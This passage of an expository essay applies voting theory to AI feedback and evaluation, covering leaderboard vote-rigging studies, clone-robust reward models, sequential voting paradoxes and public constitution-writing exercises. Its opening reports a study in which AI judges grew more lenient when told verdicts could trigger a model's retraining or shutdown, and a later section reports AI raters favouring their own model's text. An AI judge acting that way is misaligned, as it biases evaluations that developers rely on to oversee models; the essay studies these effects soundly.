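Models can also react to the consequences of a rating without a clear aim. *Context Over Content* (2026) told AI judges that their verdicts on possibly unsafe responses could lead to a model's retraining, shutdown or deployment. The judges were no stricter than usual in 58 of 72 comparisons, and usually more lenient. If they had wanted to keep unsafe models from the public, they should have become stricter when deployment was at stake, but they tended to be more lenient then too. A developer can avoid this effect by leaving the consequences out of the instructions. Other biases come from how the judging is set up. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), scores were affected when models judged their own answers and when they could see whose answer they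 were judging.

### Manipulated leaderboards

Public leaderboards accept votes from almost anyone and rank products worth a great deal of money. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how far strategic votes could move a ranking, using more than 100,000 stored votes on 55 models from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They added up to 10,000 strategic votes at a time. The most successful model rose 20 places, and 23 models rose by more than ten. A gain of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes, or under 2% of the total. When they combined false votes with favourable prompts and extra entries, a model could rise up to 45 places.

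The site's Bradley–Terry ranking behaves much like a Borda count, so even a vote between two other models can help a voter's favourite. Models near the top were harder to move, partly because they had already been in more comparisons.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that about a thousand votes could shift the ranking in an undefended offline copy of Chatbot Arena. The researchers then worked with the site's operators on protections, including bot detection and logins, and estimate that these make an attack much more expensive.

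Detecting suspicious voting can reduce the effect of rigging but does not eliminate it. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), detecting users who repeatedly cast the same kind of vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple form of rigging. Filtering out unusual votes was less effective against subtler forms, which still raised a model by more than six places.

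These studies show that manipulation is possible, but not that anyone has done it. The two that give vote counts used stored votes or an offline copy of the site, and neither identifies a developer who rigged a live ranking. Fleisig and colleagues mention complaints by Singh and colleagues about real conduct on LMArena, where private testing before release and uneven sampling may have favoured some companies. The extent of this conduct is disputed, and the complaints concern access to data and the choice of models rather than false votes.

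The absence of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that raters are honest, because a careful manipulator looks like an ordinary visitor with unusual taste, and the forms of rigging that are hardest to detect are the least likely to be recorded. There is even less evidence about the ratings that users give inside a chatbot, because all three studies concern leaderboards. Those ratings are probably harder to exploit than a public ranking, since a developer can compare them with an account's history and need not reveal how it uses them.

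### Who has a motive?

Developers of competing models have the clearest motive to vote strategically. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a model's leaderboard position affects publicity, funding and which model people choose, and therefore revenue. Developers also have the technical skill to manipulate a ranking and can see whether the attempt worked.

Paid annotators usually have less reason to care which response wins. They are paid for completed work and may never use the model they help train. This gives them a reason to hurry or to guess what a reviewer wants, and both produce bad labels even when the annotators aren't being strategic. An annotator with strong political or moral views might still try to steer the result, especially if she knows only one person labels each pair.

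Ordinary users care how a model behaves, but one person's rating has so little effect that working out a strategic one is hardly worth the effort. Organised groups are a bigger concern, because a campaign that wants a model to treat its cause favourably can coordinate many accounts in a way that separate raters can't. None of the studies above measures how often annotators, users or campaigns try this.

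AI raters have whatever stake their instructions or training give them. Ali's representatives, for example, defended their groups because he told them to. A hundred people will usually include some who look ahead and some who don't, but a hundred copies of one model may all behave alike, as Llama 4 Scout did in its 30 identical bids. This matters for the mixed panels of the previous section, because the share of strategic raters in a panel of copies could change from almost none to almost all when the developer switches to a new model.

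## What changes when a model writes the candidates?

Voting theory usually starts from a fixed list of candidates, such as a committee's handful of options, that everyone knows before the vote. A language model can write hundreds of responses to one prompt. Many will be nearly the same, and whoever runs the model decides which ones the raters see. The earlier results still apply to any given list, but they don't cover how the list was made.

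### Near-identical responses

Clones are candidates so alike that every rater ranks them next to each other, though raters may disagree about which clone is better. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether a candidate outside the group wins, or which outside candidate wins. It may change which clone wins. Nicolaus Tideman introduced the condition in 1987, and Conitzer and colleagues consider it important for chatbots, whose responses to a prompt may often be very similar.

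They give the example of a group choosing a restaurant by plurality. At first, 52% prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Indian one. Then someone lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant as separate options. Its supporters split evenly, so each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

Under the Borda count, a duplicate can instead help the response it copies. Suppose three of five raters prefer response A to B, so A wins by 3 points to 2. If we then add a slightly worse copy of B, which all five raters rank just below B, A has 6 points, B has 7 and the copy has 2, so B wins. B gains a point from all five raters because they rank it above its copy, while A gains a point only from the three who prefer it to B. Standard RLHF with balanced comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, so its reward model would also score B above A.

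Duplicating one response can even decide a contest between two others. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove this for the Bradley–Terry fit with an example of three responses and three groups of raters. The totals below add up each response's share of votes against every response on the list, counting one half for the comparison with itself:

| Response | Total with a, b and c | Total after adding a copy of c |
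|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Although nobody's opinion of a or b has changed, the copy moves the highest reward from a to b, because b gets 64% of the votes against c and a gets only 45%.

Instant runoff is independent of clones, apart from ties. In the restaurant example, one floor is eliminated first, its votes pass to the other floor, and the Chinese restaurant wins by 52% to 48%. This holds in general because a ballot that ranks an eliminated clone first passes to another clone as long as one remains.

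The Schulze method is also independent of clones. It compares chains of majority wins, where each chain is as strong as its narrowest majority. Candidate X defeats Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain back, and the winner is a candidate that no other defeats. A clone has the same majorities against outsiders as the original, so it can't make any chain between outsiders stronger. The method elects the Condorcet winner from honest ballots, but it is a one-ballot rule and shares the weakness of Copeland's rule. It also elects B in the earlier example where six of nine ballots falsely put B first.

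Under weakest-link voting, honest raters get the same protection from clones as under instant runoff, because the two rules eliminate the same candidates in the same order (if instant runoff keeps eliminating candidates after one has a majority). Strategic raters are protected whenever there is a Condorcet winner, because a copy of a losing response also loses to that winner. If someone copies the Condorcet winner, whichever version the majority prefers becomes the new Condorcet winner.

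Elimination by Borda score is less reliable when majority preferences form a cycle, even with honest raters. Suppose four raters rank three responses A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. C has the fewest points and is eliminated, and A then beats B by seven votes to three. Now add a copy of A, with the raters evenly divided over which version is better. B does badly against both versions and is eliminated first. One version of A is eliminated next, and C beats the other by six votes to four, so adding the copy changes the winner from A to C.

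### Making reward models robust to near-duplicates

A developer can easily merge exact duplicates before training. Real responses are more likely to differ by a synonym or a rearranged sentence, so Procaccia and colleagues define robustness to approximate clones. They represent each response as a point in space, for instance by its embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from the text. A training method is robust to approximate clones if the change in every reward from adding a point can be made arbitrarily small by placing that point close enough to an existing one.

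The standard fit fails this test. Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. On a square with responses at three of its corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth response is added close to the third, their combined weight is 0.42, and the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The rewards then rank responses by a weighted win rate, in which ten similar opponents together count for little more than one.

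To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and act as three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but gave art the highest once they added near-duplicates. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards both times.

They built this example to show the problem, and they say it doesn't indicate how common clones are in practice. Their proof needs many comparisons between each pair of responses, but in practice each response may appear in only one comparison. It also assumes that every rater values nearby responses almost equally, which may fail if an embedding places "take this with alcohol" close to "don't take this with alcohol". The weighted win rate is still a kind of Borda count, so raters can still bury a rival.

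### Does a long list have a Condorcet winner?

A Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of candidates grows. Bag and colleagues report that, for random preferences, the chance falls to about 70% with seven candidates.

Liu and colleagues prove what happens as the number of responses, n, keeps growing while the number of raters, m, stays fixed. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls in proportion to

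$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}$$

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three raters, this is one over the square root of n, so four times as many responses roughly halve the probability. With more raters (in odd numbers), it falls faster, approaching one over n.

Mathematicians already knew this for an odd number of raters and completely random rankings. Liu and colleagues extend it to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a weight, and a rater builds her ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The result holds as long as the weights stay within fixed limits. It holds even if a minority of raters rank the responses in any way, provided their rankings don't depend on the majority's.

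This applies even to a clear favourite. Suppose one response has a weight of 10 and all the others have a weight of 1. A rater prefers the favourite to any one rival with probability 10/11, so a majority of three raters prefers the rival only about 2.3% of the time. But against 100 rivals, the favourite loses to two or three of them on average, and a single loss stops it from being the Condorcet winner.

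With 31 raters instead of three, the favourite would almost never lose to any of the 100. The theorem applies to a few raters facing a very long list, which resembles much AI feedback, but it is less of a concern for a developer who can afford a larger panel.

Liu and colleagues also show that as the list of responses grows, it becomes almost certain to contain a majority cycle. This matters for a reward model, because they prove that its scores can reproduce every majority preference only if there are no cycles. It matters less for choosing a winner, because a cycle among poor responses doesn't stop a better one from beating them all.

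#### Are real preferences like random ones?

These assumptions about raters are probably not very realistic. Liu and colleagues call completely random rankings a strong and often unrealistic assumption. Their Luce model allows for better and worse responses, but it treats raters as independent draws from one population, with no like-minded groups. Real raters may mostly agree that a false or rude answer is bad. If responses differ mainly in one respect, such as how detailed they are, and each rater prefers those nearest her own ideal, a Condorcet winner always exists when the number of raters is odd.

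Responses from one model may be so similar that raters choose between them almost at random. Cycles should then be common among these responses, but they would do little harm because it hardly matters which one wins. Cycles among responses that differ in substance are more worrying.

Pásztor and colleagues cite studies that found cycles in both human feedback and labels from language models. Those findings don't show how often cycles leave a list of, say, sixteen responses without a Condorcet winner. A developer could measure this by having one panel rank such lists in full for a sample of prompts.

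Longer lists of responses also need larger panels of raters. Weakest-link voting is guaranteed to have an equilibrium when n ≥ 2k − 1, where n is the number of raters and k is the number of candidates. For sixteen responses, this condition requires at least 31 raters. Each rater would vote in fifteen rounds and could face any of 65,519 possible groups of remaining responses.

### Who draws up the list?

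A candidate can affect a result without winning. In the cycle of three medical answers, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose the rule picks A. If the person who submitted B prefers C to A, she can withdraw B, and C then wins because it beats A.

Economists use the term strategic candidacy for entering or withdrawing from an election to change who wins. Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton proved in 2001 that essentially every reasonable voting rule is vulnerable to it. With at least three potential candidates, if a rule always elects a unanimous first choice and has no dictator, then for some preferences a losing candidate can get a winner it likes better by withdrawing. In their theorem, candidates are people with preferences, which a model's response doesn't have, though the company or rater that submits it may.

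A Condorcet winner limits this power, because it remains the Condorcet winner no matter which other responses are removed. Under a rule that reliably elects it, someone can defeat it only by keeping it off the list or adding a response that beats it.

Adding a response can change the winner. If the medical question starts with only A and B, A wins by two votes to one. Adding C creates the cycle. If the raters then vote strategically between pairs of responses, with C last on the agenda, B wins. B can also win in some equilibria of weakest-link voting with three copies of each rater. A person who wanted B to win would have to think of an answer like C, which loses to B and beats A. With a language model and a good predictor of the raters' preferences, they could generate thousands of answers and search for one.

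Leaving a response out is simpler still, and it can happen by accident. A prompt for a reassuring tone may produce sixteen reassuring answers, and no voting rule can then elect a blunt one. Sampling can have the same effect. If a model gives a certain kind of answer 2% of the time, sixteen independent samples will include none of that kind about 72% of the time, and 32 samples will include none more than half the time. This is a problem if most raters would have preferred that kind of answer.

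### Filtering before the vote

Developers who generate many responses will usually want to discard some before asking people to judge the rest. If a filter removes several at once, the elimination guarantee no longer holds. Later rounds can only find the Condorcet winner among the remaining responses, which may not be the Condorcet winner of the full list.

Duplicates make this worse. In the earlier example, two people rank three colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. If nine nearly identical shades replace red, and everyone ranks the shades in the same order, blue is still the Condorcet winner. But the four highest-ranked shades of red have Borda scores of 47, 42, 37 and 32, and blue has only 30. A filter that keeps the four highest scores would pass four shades of red to the raters and drop blue, which most of them like best.

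A less strict filter that, like Nanson's rule, removes only responses with below-average scores would keep blue if raters are honest, since the average here is 25. But many filters don't use votes on the current responses. A reward model trained on other prompts may give the Condorcet winner a low score for reasons unrelated to these raters.

Letting raters add responses would reduce the developer's control. Conitzer and colleagues mention a version of this, in which evaluators write the response they would prefer. Merging near-duplicates before filtering would also help, as would drawing responses from several models with different prompts. But whoever decides which responses count as duplicates and which models take part can still shape the list.

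### When a rater and a candidate share a model

If AI raters judge AI-written candidates, some may be judging text from the same model they run on. Researchers use the term "self-preference" for a model scoring its own text above other text that people consider equally good. Human judgments are needed for comparison because a strong model may rate its own answers highly just because they are better.

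In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own writing from that of people and other models better than chance. When they trained models to recognise their own text more accurately, the models' preference for that text rose with their accuracy. Both models are old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the more recent *Agents-as-Peers* also found that self-judging matters.

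Self-preference need not be strategic. A rater that truly prefers its own model's text votes sincerely when it chooses that text, and voting rules take such preferences as given. Suppose six independent raters prefer response B to A by four votes to two. Add three copies of the model that wrote A, all of which favour it, and A wins by five votes to four. If A also beats the other responses, it is now the Condorcet winner, and a rule that reliably elects the Condorcet winner will elect it. Repeated elimination does not prevent this, because it follows the preference of the panel's majority.

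A developer can therefore address the problem by using raters from model families that wrote none of the candidates, or by giving all the copies of one model a single vote between them. Hiding the author's name may not be enough if a model can recognise its own style. Raters could also abstain from comparisons that involve their own model's text, but then different raters would decide different pairs, which can create preference cycles that would not arise if the full panel voted on every pair.

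If one model wrote all the candidates, its copies have no single candidate to favour as their own. They may still prefer typical responses to unusual ones. Typical responses already have an advantage because the model produces them more often, and this preference would add to it.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine helps a group write a statement that its members can support. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each participant first writes an opinion on a question. As *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains, a language model then drafts group statements, for example 32, and a reward model predicts how each participant would rank them. The Schulze method combines these predicted rankings, so the procedure is a simulated election. The participants also rank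 statements themselves, criticise the winner, and receive revised versions. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

The study's 5,734 participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements. Participants often moved towards a shared position afterwards.

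The Schulze method is a sensible choice for 32 drafts from one model, since many are likely to be near-duplicates. Weakest-link voting would take 31 rounds and would need 63 participants to meet the condition above.

But the Schulze method doesn't stop people from burying a rival when they rank statements themselves. Suppose nine participants vote on three statements:

| Number of participants | True ranking | Ballot |
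|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 4 | B, A, C | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B |

If everyone voted honestly, A would win as the Condorcet winner. With the four false ballots, A beats B by five votes to four, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by six to three. The chain from B through C to A is stronger than A's direct win over B, so B wins.

In the simulated election, predicted raters can't vote strategically, but participants write the opinions that the predictions are based on. A participant who states a more extreme view than she holds might change her predicted ranking. She might also change the drafts being ranked, because the model writes them from the same opinions. In an ordinary election, a false ballot can't add candidates. There seems to be no published test of how far a participant could move the Habermas Machine's result in this way.

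The drafts also depend on how the developers trained the model. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the training data, optimisation target and aggregation method all build in a view of what deliberation is for. It also cites Volpe, who doubts that deliberation should aim at consensus. A system that searches for widely acceptable statements may never draft one that sets out a real disagreement, so participants would not be able to rank it.

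### Choosing several statements from all possible ones

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) addresses the problem of omitted candidates more directly. It treats every statement that anyone could write as a candidate, and uses a language model to search for a short list of statements that represents groups of participants in proportion to their size.

Suppose 100 people are to receive five statements, each representing 20 of them. The language model looks for the statement that some group of 20 would like best. The procedure adds it to the list, sets aside the 20 people who rate it highest, and repeats the search with the remaining 80. If the model always finds the best statement, no group of 20 would all rate some other possible statement above a certain level while each rating the statement that represents them below it. This guarantee covers even statements that never appeared in a draft,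 so no rule that chooses from a fixed list can offer it.

The guarantee depends on the model's searches and on its predictions of what people would think of a new statement. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives guarantees that still hold approximately when the searches are imperfect. It also limits the total length of the list of statements and provides a working system called PROSE.

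Proportional lists allow a distinct kind of strategic misreporting. A participant who expects others' opinions to put a statement she agrees with on the list can omit that view and claim to care only about another issue. The list may then include statements she agrees with on both. A model that treats written opinions as sincere has no obvious way to detect this strategy.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds a single statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from a list of complete statements. It treats each choice of token as a public decision that should be fair to all participants. This avoids a vote among near-identical drafts, but the model that suggests the tokens still influences which statements the procedure can produce.

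In all these systems, people have to read and respond, and *Habermolt* (2026) identifies their attention as the main limit on participation. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This would remove a practical obstacle to repeated elimination, since software can vote in 31 rounds with little effort from the person it represents. But if the representatives run on the same model that drafts the statements, that model's preferences could count once for every participant.

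## Do the results carry over when one model learns from votes on many prompts?

The elimination theorems concern a single decision and assume that raters care only about which candidate wins. In training, votes on thousands of prompts shape one model. A rater who likes a joke in a birthday message may still vote against it because she fears the model will start joking about medical symptoms. Her vote is therefore weak evidence of which birthday message she prefers. Conitzer and colleagues point out that treating the responses to one prompt as the candidates leaves open how to generalise to other prompts.

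### Two linked prompts

Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011), in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, study voters who decide several yes-or-no issues one after another. In their first example, three residents vote on a swimming pool and then a tennis court. Three raters could have the same preferences when they compare answers to two prompts about medicines. They choose between an answer with sources and one without on the first prompt, then between an answer with a safety warning and one without on the second. The model will apply both results to all its medical answers, and raters 2 and 3 think that sources and warnings together make an answer too long.

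| Rater | Ranking of the possible models, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | both, warnings only, sources only, neither |
| 2 | sources only, both, warnings only, neither |
| 3 | warnings only, neither, sources only, both |

The developer holds the vote on sources first and announces the result. If sources win, raters 2 and 3 will vote against warnings, and the model will give sources only. If sources lose, all three will vote for warnings. The first vote is therefore a choice between sources only and warnings only. Rater 1 prefers warnings only, so she votes against sources, even though she wants sources whether or not the model also gives warnings. Rater 3 also votes against sources, and the model gives warnings only.

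Honest raters would have chosen the answer with sources in the first vote, because raters 1 and 2 both prefer it whatever happens on the second prompt. That answer loses even though it is the Condorcet winner on the first prompt alone. Nobody gains by lying in a single majority vote between two responses, but here rater 1 votes against their own preference in the first vote to change the result of the next.

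### Voting on a series of issues

In the general model, voters decide p issues by majority in a fixed order and learn each result before the next vote. Each voter ranks all 2^p possible combinations of results without ties. Everyone knows the order of the issues, everyone's ranking, and that everyone votes strategically.

The voters reason backward from the last vote, as raters do in one-by-one elimination, so each vote becomes a choice between two known combinations. Xia and colleagues prove that this leads to exactly one result, given a tie-breaking rule if the number of voters is even. Weakest-link voting, by contrast, can have several possible winners when there is a majority cycle.

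The procedure is a special case of the binary votes that McKelvey and Niemi analysed, so strategic voters still choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. But each candidate is now a combination of responses to all the prompts. The developer is therefore guaranteed to get the model that a majority prefers to every other possible model, if one exists, but that model may not give the majority's favourite response to each prompt.

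The uniqueness result applies only to issues with two options. If raters used weakest-link voting to choose among four responses to each prompt, they could still reason backward as long as each vote had a Condorcet winner among the four complete models it might lead to.

### How bad can the result be?

Suppose a third prompt decides whether the model ends its answers with a follow-up question. There are now eight possible models, and the raters' four favourites are as follows:

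| Rater | Four best models, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | sources and warnings; sources and a question; sources only; none of the three |
| 2 | sources and a question; sources only; none of the three; sources and warnings |
| 3 | sources only; none of the three; sources and warnings; sources and a question |

Everyone ranks the other four models lower. From best to worst, these are the model with all three features, the one with only warnings, the one with only a question, and the one with warnings and a question. All three raters therefore want sources, whatever the results of the other votes.

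The raters vote on sources first, then on warnings, then on the question. If sources win and warnings lose, raters 1 and 2 will add a question. Raters 1 and 3 prefer sources with warnings to sources with a question, so they would vote for warnings. If sources lose, everyone will reject the other two features. The first vote is therefore a choice between sources with warnings and none of the three, and raters 2 and 3 prefer none. The model ends up with no sources, warnings or questions, although every rater would prefer sources alone. If the vote on sources came last, everyone would vote for them, and the result would be sources with warnings.

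Larger cases can be much worse. With ten issues there are 1,024 combinations. Xia and colleagues prove that for 201 or more voters, there are preferences under which every voter ranks the winning combination among the seven worst. They also all prefer the same 968 other combinations to it. (The paper's formula gives 969 because it counts the winner itself.)

The winning combination also cannot rank below seventh from the bottom for all voters at once. It has to win ten majority contests in the backward reasoning, so voters on average rank it above more than five of those ten opponents. At least one voter must therefore rank it above at least six of them, which puts it seventh from the bottom or higher for that voter.

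Whoever sets the order of the issues has power over the outcome. With four issues and at least 158 voters, there are preferences for which each of the 16 combinations wins under some order. Drawing the order at random doesn't always help, because with ten issues and at least 2,048 voters, the same combination can win in every order even though every voter ranks it among the 12 worst.

Xia and colleagues construct these preferences to find the worst case, and their theorems don't show how often real voters would have similar ones. In the worst case, some ordinary voting rules do just as badly even when everyone votes honestly. An earlier version of their paper shows that Simpson's rule can elect a candidate that every voter ranks among the three worst.

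### Which preferences avoid the problem?

Some restrictions on preferences make the worst case milder. With ten issues and enough voters, it changes as follows:

| Restriction on preferences | Worst case among 1,024 combinations |
|---|---|
| None | Every voter ranks the result among the 7 worst |
| A voter's view on an issue depends only on the results of earlier issues | Every voter ranks it among the 10 worst |
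| A voter's view on an issue depends on no other issue (separable preferences) | Every voter ranks it among the 64 worst |
| Each issue matters more than all later ones together (lexicographic preferences) | At least one voter ranks it among the 256 best |

If all voters have separable preferences, or all have lexicographic ones, strategic voting gives the same result as honest voting. Only lexicographic preferences remove the paradox, and they also ensure that at least half the voters rank the result in the better half of the list.

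The restriction in the second row hardly helps strategic voters, but a developer can sometimes get around this by reversing the order of the votes. Strategic voters then choose what honest voters would have chosen in the original order. In the example with two prompts, views on warnings depend on the result for sources, but not the other way round. If strategic raters vote on warnings first, the result is sources only, the same as when honest raters vote on sources first.

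Separable preferences are plausible for unrelated prompts, such as a request for a recipe and a question about a faulty program. *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes* calls separability "extremely demanding" as a general assumption. It fails when a rater wants consistency across prompts, for instance if she accepts jokes about one political party only if the model will also joke about the other. Lexicographic preferences are implausible for thousands of prompts, since every rater would have to care more about the first prompt than about all the others combined. They might fit a short list of principles if everyone puts safety first.

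Even separable preferences might not be enough in training. In Xia and colleagues' voting model, a vote settles only its own issue, whereas a label can also change the AI model's answers to other prompts. The rater who votes against the birthday joke may have separable preferences about the finished model's answers, but she votes that way because of how the model learns. Strategyproof voting by query avoids both difficulties by assuming that each vote decides one query and that a rater's welfare adds up across queries.

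Asking raters to compare whole models, each specified by one response per prompt, doesn't solve the problem either. Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, explain that separate votes can lead to paradoxes, but ranking every combination is practically impossible. With 10,000 prompts and four responses each, the number of combinations has 6,021 digits.

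### The theorem's assumptions and a labelling job

Linked prompts are only one difficulty, because a large labelling job would also fall short of the elimination theorem's assumptions on a single prompt.

The theorem assumes that raters know one another's preferences. That is unlikely on platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, where developers have recruited labellers. The labellers could learn from published results and adjust their votes. But *Convergence in Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* (Kavner, Meir and colleagues, 2023) shows that voters who keep revising their votes on several issues may never settle on final votes, though they do under certain limits on their preferences or their uncertainty.

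Raters also need a stake in the result, which paid annotators may not have. Without one, they have no reason to work out what would happen after each elimination.

The same raters must vote in every round, but some may not return. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of how people judge responses to contested prompts, recruited about 1,000 people, and 685 of them came back for a follow-up. If two-thirds of a seven-person panel returned each time, about three would be left for the third round. The comparison is rough, because the return rate depends on whom the researchers invited and how much they paid.

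The proof that weakest-link voting has an equilibrium requires at least seven raters when there are four responses. Developers who have one person label each prompt fall far short of that. *CoVal* had about 17 participants per prompt, so panels of seven or more are possible, at least for 986 prompts.

### The number of ballots

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts with four responses each, and seven raters judge every prompt. These totals are simple arithmetic, not findings from a study:

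| Method | Judgements per rater on each prompt | Total | Waves of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank all four responses once | 1 | 70,000 rankings | 1 |
| Weakest-link voting | 3 | 210,000 ballots | 3 |
| Compare every pair separately | 6 | 420,000 judgements | 1 |

Ranking four responses is harder and takes longer than naming one. The developer can split the 70,000 rankings into 420,000 pairwise labels, so comparing every pair separately is probably the most wasteful method. Weakest-link voting needs half as many judgements as comparing every pair, but three times as many as ranking.

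Waiting between rounds may be a bigger obstacle than the number of ballots. All the prompts can go through a round at the same time, but raters can't start the next round on a prompt until everyone has voted in the previous one. If the same seven people judged everything, each would cast 30,000 ballots, which is 500 hours of work at one a minute.

A single important decision would take far fewer ballots. If a developer trained four models and asked seven raters to choose one, three rounds would take 21 ballots. Links between prompts would no longer matter, because each candidate would be a complete model. But the raters would first have to find out how the models behave, which might take much longer than voting.

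### Choosing principles for a model

Repeated ballots suit principles better than training prompts, because there are far fewer principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked 1,002 American adults how an AI chatbot should behave. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

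Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups based on their votes. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other, for example, scores 0.72. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for training.

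A strategic participant could exploit this one-ballot rule. Because only 95 ideas could be included, she could help one statement by disagreeing with others near the cut-off. Multiplying the shares also gives each member of a smaller group more influence. Suppose the groups have 800 and 200 members, and everyone supports a statement. If 50 members of the small group switch to "disagree", the score falls from 1 to 0.75, but if 50 members of the large group switch, it falls only to 0.94. Since the groups depend on the votes, a participant might even choose her group by how she votes. Participants probably had little to gain here, because they mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart.

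Participants voted on each statement separately, so they couldn't support one principle only if another was included. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model. They describe one stage of voting, with no second vote on the shortlist.

Participants in other public exercises did not make the final choice either. In June 2023, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted statements about making AI safe, and OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts. Where they disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, a model or a researcher proposed changes, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OpenAI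 did not check the final proposals with participants, which it lists as a limitation.

*CoVal* grew out of the same exercise and did include a second vote. In the first study, participants also rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10. Hitzig and colleagues average these ratings, which rewards exaggeration. In the follow-up, participants ranked the crowd's earlier favourite against two rewritten versions of it. The rewritten versions were new candidates, though, and no round eliminated any candidates.

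Repeated elimination would have been practical in projects of this size. If the 1,002 participants in Collective Constitutional AI had chosen among five draft constitutions by weakest-link voting, four rounds would have taken 4,008 ballots, about a tenth of the votes they actually cast. Publishing the earlier votes would have told participants some of what the theorem assumes they know about one another's preferences.

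The candidates in such a vote should be complete drafts. Voting on each principle separately would bring back the problem of linked issues, and voting on every possible list soon becomes unmanageable, since there are 70 ways to choose just four principles from eight. But whoever wrote the five drafts would have much the same power over the result as whoever runs the model that drafts statements for the Habermas Machine.

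None of these projects tested repeated elimination. The experiment in which language models voted one another out of a debate came closer, but it couldn't identify strategic votes. It is uncertain whether any other published AI project has tested repeated elimination with strategic raters. In a small first test, a panel of nine could choose among five draft constitutions and be paid according to which draft wins, as in the laboratory elections.
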